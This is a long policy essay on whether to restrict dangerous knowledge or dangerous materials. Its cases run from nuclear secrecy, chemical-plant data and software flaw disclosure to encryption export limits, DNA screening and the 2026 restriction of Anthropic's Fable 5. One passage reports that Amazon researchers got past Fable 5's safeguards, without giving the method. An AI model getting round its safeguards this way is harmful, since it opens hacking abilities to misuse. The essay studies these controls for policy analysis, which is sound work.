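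The strongest argument for openness here is about the designers rather than the operators. The IAEA's experts thought that an independent safety review would surely have found the faults, and events after the accident support them. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the rods. Foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the surge in power from the Soviet data, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. They had found the flaw within about a year of receiving incomplete data, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

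### Worst-case data on American chemical plants

In the 1990s American law began to require more than 15,000 plants that held large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to estimate the effects of a worst-case release and make the results public. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put their reports on the internet, expecting that public pressure would make companies safer. The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the best American target.

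The EPA posted the reports without the worst-case sections, but anyone could still have requested those sections under freedom of information law. Congress closed that route for at least a year with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), one of the few laws to require so direct a comparison of Δp with Δq. The act required the president to assess both the added risk of terrorism and the accidents that publicity might prevent, and then to write a rule that made both terrorist and accidental releases as unlikely as possible.

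The resulting rule, the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), rested on two assessments. One found that some of the data would help criminals choose targets or make an attack deadlier. The other found that publishing the data would probably lead to significantly fewer and milder accidents. Neither quantified its conclusion. When members of the public complained about this, the agencies replied that they had no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack.

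The evidence for the benefit came from another programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, under which factories report the pollution they emit. Factories that newspapers had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than others did. Critics answered that regulation and economics explained most of the cuts, and that an actual emission is not comparable with a hypothetical accident. A further problem is that factories with unusually high emissions in one year tend to emit less later, whatever the newspapers print. But the agencies found that even factories with fairly low emissions improved more after bad publicity. This is reasonable evidence that publicity changes what companies do, but only indirect evidence that it prevents explosions.

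The agencies proposed to let people read the worst-case sections on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor could see the sections for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but not make copies. People could also look up on a website whether a worst-case release might reach a given address. The final rule kept the reading rooms and the address search.

This was a clever compromise, because a family needs to know about the plant down the road, while an attacker may want to compare plants across the country. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read about all 15,000. But journalists and safety researchers also want to compare plants, and the limit obstructs them just as much. The agencies' own case for publicity was based on pollution data that anyone could easily get and use. The law did let the EPA give the data to qualified researchers, which partly solves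 the problem.

People sometimes cite the explosion at West, Texas, as proof that such secrecy causes harm. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot there set off a large store of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the firefighters did not understand that the fertiliser could explode. Knowing this might have saved them.

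However, the 1999 law was not the reason they lacked it. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list for worst-case reports, so the company's report dealt with a leak of ammonia gas instead, and someone who read it in a reading room would have learned about the wrong danger. The company had told state officials about its ammonium nitrate under a separate law, but this did not lead to training or a plan for the fire brigade. The accident is better evidence of a gap in regulation, and of how little information helps when it is only filed, than of harm from secrecy. Texas nevertheless responded with more secrecy. In 2014 its attorney general ruled that the state could withhold such chemical inventories from the public on security grounds, and suggested that residents ask the companies themselves.

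As of 2026, the worst-case sections are still available only on paper. In 2024 the EPA put much of the other information from the plants' reports into an online tool, but it took the tool down in April 2025 after industry groups called it a security risk. That left reading rooms and formal records requests as the main ways to see a full report.

### Software flaws

Software offers much better evidence, because researchers can count flaws, repairs and attacks. Someone who finds a flaw has three main options. Full disclosure means publishing the details at once, so that users can protect themselves and the company is under pressure to act. Non-disclosure means telling nobody, or telling only the company and letting it decide the timing. Coordinated disclosure means telling the company privately and publishing later, usually after a repair or a fixed deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, an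 American clearing house for such reports, has traditionally allowed 45 days, and Google's Project Zero research team allows 90.

Publishing software flaws seems to speed up their repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that, among flaws from the early 2000s, a company that had not yet repaired a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment if the flaw was already public. A credible threat of publication may be enough to have this effect. Project Zero, which gives companies a deadline before it publishes a flaw, reported that they took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. That trend has no comparison group, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

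Publishing a flaw also attracts attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were still secret. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides can use these numbers. For those 18 flaws, secrecy gave defenders no protection from the attackers who mattered most, and it kept everyone else from noticing the attacks for ten months. But the early attacks were few, and publication gave the method to many more attackers. The study also looked only at flaws already being exploited, so it doesn't show how many others stayed secret without causing harm.

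Attackers can study a software patch to work out what flaw it fixes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks jumped when a company patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. The harm from this jump depends largely on how quickly users install the patch.

The history of one Windows flaw shows the dangers of both secrecy and disclosure. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years to use it for spying. The agency then lost control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry program, which locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, most of those computers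 would probably have had the fix by then, but some would not, because their owners had already gone two months without installing a free one.

This evidence favours coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline. The private period gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers can learn of it from the publication, and the deadline gives it a reason to act. Coordinated disclosure works less well for flaws in equipment that nobody can update, because publishing them may help attackers for years and hardly help defenders at all.

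### A head start with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did something similar to coordinated disclosure, but it delayed general access to a tool that could find many flaws rather than the news of a single flaw. Its AI model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

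Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws, which it then fixed in Firefox 150, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. An earlier Anthropic model had helped it find 22 for Firefox 148. These figures do not measure the newer model's advantage over the earlier one, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos on important parts of its own systems, where the model could combine several minor flaws and check whether an attacker could really use them. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

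A limited release protects the organisations on the list and the people who use their software. Everyone else must wait, including smaller companies and most foreign ones. This delay can also hurt the organisations on the list, since attackers can enter a well-defended network through a weaker partner. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the failure of major European banks would hurt the United States too.

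### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government cut off foreigners' access to both, which in effect cut off access for everyone.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the order in a letter that put both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers.

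Amazon alarmed officials by reporting that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, but Fortune (2026) reported that officials still believed the method unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, the administration's former head of AI policy, said that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

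China was another concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. A ban on foreign users fits that concern fairly well, but it does not fit the concern about weak safeguards, which an American criminal could also exploit. Swire thinks the government actually wanted to block everyone and used export controls because they were the legal tool it had. Swire compares the episode to the encryption controls of the 1990s.

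Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) to protest against the order. Nearly 150 security specialists had signed the letter by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that judging whether code is secure is a defensive ability that any model needs to write secure code. They said other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce what had alarmed the government, so the order had taken the best tools from defenders without removing a real danger. They asked that any future rules rest on scientific tests, go through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires.

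Two of these claims are in tension. If other models can do the same work, attackers lose little from the ban, but defenders also lose little, because they can use those models too. The signatories' case is strongest if the ability that alarmed the government was common but the rest of the model was unusually useful, because the order would then have removed a lot of useful capability to suppress something available elsewhere.

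Anthropic's own tests support the first half of that. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how someone could exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tried could do so too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, also described them as defensive work. The method therefore added little marginal uplift. That does not settle the question about China, where the worry was access to Mythos itself.

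Even if Fable 5 was ahead of its rivals, it would not have stayed ahead for long. In the *Guardian*, the security expert Bruce Schneier assumed that other leading models were no more than a few months behind and openly available ones less than a year behind. In an extract on the Berkman Klein Center's page *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves*, he concludes that a ban could delay the problem only briefly. A short delay can still be valuable, as Glasswing was meant to show, but only if defenders can use the time to repair things, and the June order took the tool away from them too.

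The government can reasonably reply that it had about a day to judge a warning from a serious company, and that a pause is easier to undo than a wave of attacks. The pause was short. Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government and Anthropic learned something during the pause, which gave it some option value. But the most informative test was running Amazon's examples on a few other models, and that did not require taking Fable 5 away from anyone.

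No one has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during those 19 days, or of the attacks that the order prevented. Defenders kept access to Anthropic's older models and to those of other companies, so the direct harm to security was probably modest. It would have been greater if the order had lasted longer or if no other model had been nearly as capable.

Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, so users get a weaker answer instead of none. Security specialists told Axios that companies might now remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid similar trouble. Such a chilling effect would reach models that the order never named. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, a briefing for American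 legislators, describes the order as confirming foreign customers' fear that Washington can switch off the American technology they depend on. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor in England, told Scientific American that these customers may turn to Chinese models, over which the United States would have no control.

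## Choosing between controls on knowledge and controls on materials

The order against Fable 5 stopped people from using a tool but left them free to publish software flaws and explain how to find them. Governments that fear misuse can often choose whether to restrict what people may know or what they may obtain and do.

Because the probabilities of completing each stage of an attack multiply, halving an attacker's chance of getting the materials lowers the risk as much as halving the chance of getting the knowledge. The better control is the one that reduces the attacker's chance more for the same harm to everyone else. Controls on materials still work against people who already know what to do, but when an attack needs only a computer, restricting knowledge may be the only option.

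### The physicists' pact

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had discovered uranium fission. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, it could start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to keep the research from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

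On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to send a cable if anyone agreed on a plan. No cable came, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

The plan arrived in a telegram at the end of March. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington, and Fermi reluctantly went along.

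Joliot refused to keep his results secret. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a single letter that an American journal had already received. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as the French knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. The French also thought that a bomb was many years away and that private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result, which made secrecy look pointless.

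On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have prompted Soviet scientists to do the same. The pact ended because it needed the consent of every group that could make the discovery, and one group refused.

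A second attempt succeeded. In June 1940, as the German army overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order. By then the work was concentrated in fewer countries, and scientists who had opposed secrecy had changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have objected six months earlier.

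### What the silence achieved

The best-known success of this secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded Fermi not to publish. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, and Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

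*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt this. The Americans measured carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons at 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value of 3.15, but almost certainly by luck, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe's figure was 7.5, just below the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. It was so high mainly because the German graphite contained boron. Bothe burned a sample and tested the ash for impurities, but he didn't know that much of the boron escapes during burning.

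Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had been impure but considered it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon in large quantities. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and its steel industry was short of coke too. The Americans succeeded with graphite only after finding an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

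Publication would therefore have told the Germans about a year sooner that graphite could work in principle, but it would not have supplied the coke. That year may still have mattered a little, because Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940. German secrecy also hindered the work, since the army shared reports only with those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

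The American silence was also a clue to the bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. According to a Soviet account quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to a discovery Flerov had helped make was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that this work was under way.

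Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, since Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western work anyway and Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already asked for a military programme. But the episode is a clear example of an attention hazard. When a whole field stops publishing, informed readers can infer where to look, though they may not notice if a journal withholds a single paper.

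### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the strictest information law in American history. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. An early draft would have controlled only technology and left basic science free. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, legislators found the line between the two too hard to draw, so the final act controlled both.

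Information normally becomes secret when officials decide it should be, but restricted data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Officials can only decide to release it. The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist working at home could, in principle, discover something and lack the clearance needed to possess it. According to Physics World, the historian Alex Wellerstein cautions that this is one interpretation the statute allows.

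In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at the commission's request.

A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 kept the category but loosened its use. Officials could previously release data only if doing so would not harm national security. Now they could release it if doing so posed no "undue risk", which allowed them to weigh the benefits. Companies could also apply for access to build power stations.

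### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the article contained restricted data and would help other countries build the weapon. *The Progressive* accepted that press freedom has limits but argued that publication would not cause the "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm" needed to justify censorship.

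Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Warren reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, but one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

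This reasoning resembles maximin because it ranks the mistakes by their worst outcomes. It does not account for how little the article changed the odds of those outcomes. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so the design was useful only to a country that already had fissile material, which is harder to obtain, or soon would.

The case collapsed because the secret was already available in scattered public sources. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, says the government admitted it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as sensitive as the article and put them on public library shelves. Trying to suppress the article then drew more people to the subject. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, an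 amateur researcher, wrote another letter explaining the design. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the government gave up the day after a Madison newspaper published Hansen's letter in September. Morland's article appeared in November.

The lawsuit had also forced the government to reveal to every foreign reader that Morland was at least roughly right, since inaccurate drawings would not have been worth taking to court. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

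### Guarding the material

Atomic bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that someone could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors can count, weigh and seal these materials, and enrichment plants and reactors are hard to hide.

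The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 moved American policy from controlling knowledge toward controlling materials. The 1946 act had rested on the assumption that helping a country build reactors would help it build weapons. Under the new act, the United States offered reactor technology abroad and relied on safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, to keep the material in civilian use. Quist points out that this meant accepting some risk. India showed that the risk was real in 1974, when it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

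In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that written information usually doesn't explain why countries that sought the bomb succeeded or failed, and that politics, expense, treaties and sabotage mattered more. Even the Soviet Union, which had stolen American designs, used them mainly to check and guide its own research. In a 1960s experiment that supports this view, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design but still had no plutonium to build it.

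The exception is knowledge of how to make the material. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs and supplier details from the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium. The commission's intervention against centrifuge research in the 1960s looks more reasonable than the case against Morland, because it restricted knowledge of how to make the scarce material.

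Wellerstein thinks the best argument for the wider secrecy is that it may slow a country down and give diplomats more time. He finds this not unreasonable but hard to prove, and he weighs it against the effect on democracy. Withholding any one detail seems trivial, but together these restrictions discouraged people from discussing nuclear policy at all, and very few officials made decisions that affected hundreds of millions of people.

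### Encryption that anyone could copy

Turning a nuclear design into a weapon requires factories. Wellerstein contrasts such designs with a computer virus, whose code is the finished weapon. Encryption software is similar to a virus in that anyone who has the code can use it at once.

Governments did most serious work on encryption in secret until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing methods that let strangers communicate securely. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned the researchers' professional society that presenting such work at an international meeting might break arms export law. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers in place of two students, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be safer if prosecuted. The next year the US government issued a patent secrecy order on a University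 of Wisconsin professor's encryption device, but withdrew it after protests. In 1981 an academic panel recommended that authors voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication, and open research continued to grow.

The government had more success with products. It classed strong encryption as a munition and generally licensed mass-market software for export only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 machines.

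The line between knowledge and product led to absurd results. The State Department let people export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the code printed in it. In 1997, supporters of the encryption program PGP used the same gap to export its source code as printed books, which they scanned in Europe.

Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, challenged the rules in court in 1995 after officials said he would need a licence to publish an encryption program, even though the purpose was academic discussion. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the constitution. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court ruled. The litigation ended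 in 2003 without a binding appeal judgment, so it did not settle how far the same argument protects other code.

After the government largely gave up the limits, many websites kept supporting the weakened export encryption for compatibility. Fifteen years later, in 2015, researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled part of the network could trick a modern browser and a website into using export-grade keys, then break them. When the Logjam team made its measurements, 8.4% of the sites offering secure connections among the million most popular were vulnerable. The users at risk included Americans, whom the limits were never meant to affect.

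In 1996 a National Research Council committee judged that the export limits had delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, which helped American intelligence, but it still recommended relaxing them. In terms of the threshold rule, the benefit shrank as foreign programmers wrote their own software, while the added danger to users persisted.

### Judging chemicals by their purpose

A ban on dangerous chemicals would close much of the chemical industry, because many weapons ingredients are also used to make plastics, dyes and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that use. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion,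 also covers poisons that nobody has yet invented.

Purpose is hard to inspect, so the convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little peaceful use, and a member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The other schedules cover chemicals with more civilian uses. Companies that handle these are subject to declaration requirements, inspections and trade limits, which are stricter for the more dangerous chemicals. Chemists can still publish on almost all of the listed chemicals, and the convention commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

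This arrangement has helped inspectors oversee the destruction of every stockpile that member states have declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. It works less well against a state that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. They also used chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories around the world need it. The general purpose criterion bans its use as a weapon, but nobody could track every cylinder.

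The lists also lag behind events. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Naming a substance on a public list reveals its identity to chemists, so even this control on materials involves a decision about information. The lists could also be slow to include the toxic molecules that drug-discovery software generated in 2022, although making one as a weapon would already be illegal.

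### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can often make a virus from its genetic sequence, and many sequences are public. Removing them from every database and library would be nearly impossible. But most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which can check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. These checks leave researchers free to read the sequence of a dangerous virus and stop only those who try to obtain its DNA without a good reason.

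Nucleic acid synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 prompted private companies to act, and that screening software followed in the mid-2000s. Adoption is still uneven. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit requirement to screen.

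On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a genetic sequence, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Newly sold benchtop machines, which print DNA in the laboratory, must block any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

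The policy still lets privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals buy from any supplier. Many suppliers may screen every customer because they also serve universities, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A would-be attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy puts the tightest limits on the buyers who were probably least worrying. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Major American suppliers support such a law, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

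Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, see other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could evade the length threshold by splitting an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that someone could alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the standards agency will get the money to run it.

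AI may weaken screening too. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that software that compares orders with a list of known threats will probably miss some AI-designed sequences over time. It recommends screening that can also recognise new dangers.

Screening by only some suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a given dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random is caught 72% of the time. But the attacker can try elsewhere after a refusal, and three independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who knows which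 suppliers do not screen succeeds on the first attempt.

These figures show why reporting refused orders matters almost as much as refusing them. They also show why the group wants to make it hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers are lax. Screening lets scientists read openly about viruses, but it depends on keeping a few facts about the screening secret.

If the checks are quick, they should burden researchers much less than secrecy would. One of Monrad and colleagues' goals is cheap and easy access for legitimate customers. But Esvelt expects the new policy to create a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers, and that work is part of C.

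### Which analogies hold

People who want tighter control of biology or AI often cite nuclear weapons, and their opponents often cite encryption. Each comparison depends on features that biology or AI may lack.

| | What is scarce | Who can make or use it | Does a copied file give the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A few states | No |
| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients; others are common | States and a few organised groups | No |
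| Encryption | Nothing | Anyone with a computer | Yes |
| Pathogens | A sample or synthetic DNA, in tiny amounts | States, trained groups, perhaps skilled individuals | Partly, since suppliers and machines turn sequences into DNA |
| AI models | Large numbers of advanced chips for training | A few companies train the best models; many people can run a copy | Yes, if the file is the trained model |

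Controls that rely on scarce materials work only partly in biology. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing kilograms, but a thief can grow more of a pathogen from a sample too small to leave a noticeable gap in a laboratory's stock. DNA synthesis companies offer another point of control, because most laboratories find it easier to order DNA than to make it. Better benchtop synthesizers could change that, so it makes sense for the new policy to control what the machines will make.

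Secrecy and diplomacy both become harder as the number of actors grows. Szilard had to persuade a handful of laboratories and still failed the first time. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that after the war, Americans trying to forecast the next atomic bomb had only one adversary to watch. Thousands of laboratories work with pathogens, so an agreement among the leading ones would leave many others free to publish. AI is closer to the nuclear case as long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, but those companies are in rival countries, and weaker developers have been catching up within months.

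Controlling AI poses two different problems because chips are hard to copy but a trained model is a file that can be copied easily. Before training, a government can control the chips, much as it controls centrifuges. After training, a developer that keeps the model on its own computers can refuse a request, check a customer or withdraw the service. Once the developer releases the file or someone steals it, controlling the model is about as hard as controlling encryption code, and no later order can bring every copy back.

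The encryption analogy is weaker on the size of the harm. Strong encryption made spying and policing harder, but it also protected nearly everyone who used it, and no single misuse threatened millions of lives. Export limits failed the threshold rule partly because the harm, H, was modest and the benefit to defenders was large. For a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, H would be far greater, so even a leaky control could be worth having. The analogy is a good warning that copying defeats controls and that deliberately weakened tools endanger their users for years, but it does not show that every control on software does more harm than good.

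Controls on materials also become more valuable as knowledge spreads. Wormuth, who heads NTI, argues for mandatory screening partly because AI now gives many more people laboratory knowledge that once took years to learn. In the earlier example of an attacker who lacked skill, AI help raised the yearly chance of a successful attack from 4 to 10 in 10,000. Screening that halved the chance of obtaining the materials would lower the yearly chance of a successful attack by 2 in 10,000 without AI help and by 5 in 10,000 with it.

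## Restricting pathogen research: editing papers, pausing work and banning funding

Screening DNA orders leaves scientists free to study dangerous viruses. Governments have also restricted the research by asking journals to edit papers, pausing work, and refusing to fund it. Editing a paper may keep a method from an attacker, but the virus can still escape from the laboratory. A pause or a funding ban can reduce both dangers, but it stops work before anyone knows what it would have found.

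### A paper about poisoned milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin in the American milk supply. They estimated that an attack at a single processing plant could poison several hundred thousand people if nobody detected it in time, and that testing milk at the plant could remove the threat for less than one cent a gallon.

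The paper was about to appear in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* when Stewart Simonson, a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the Academy to withhold it, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The Academy postponed the paper, met officials, and published it at the end of June, about a month late. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued that anyone could find the sensitive facts with a simple internet search, and that governments and the public needed to understand the danger to reduce it. The department answered that if Alberts was wrong, the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

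The attention hazard weakens Alberts's first argument, but the second is stronger. Dairy companies and state regulators could fix the weakness cheaply, but they were too many and too scattered to brief in secret. Botulinum toxin also doesn't spread from person to person, which limits the worst case. Suppressing the paper would have hidden little by then, since Wein had described the threat in the *New York Times* three days after the date of Simonson's letter.

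### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu seldom passes between people, but by early 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. In 2011 two groups with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. These two projects made the term "gain of function" common in policy debates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

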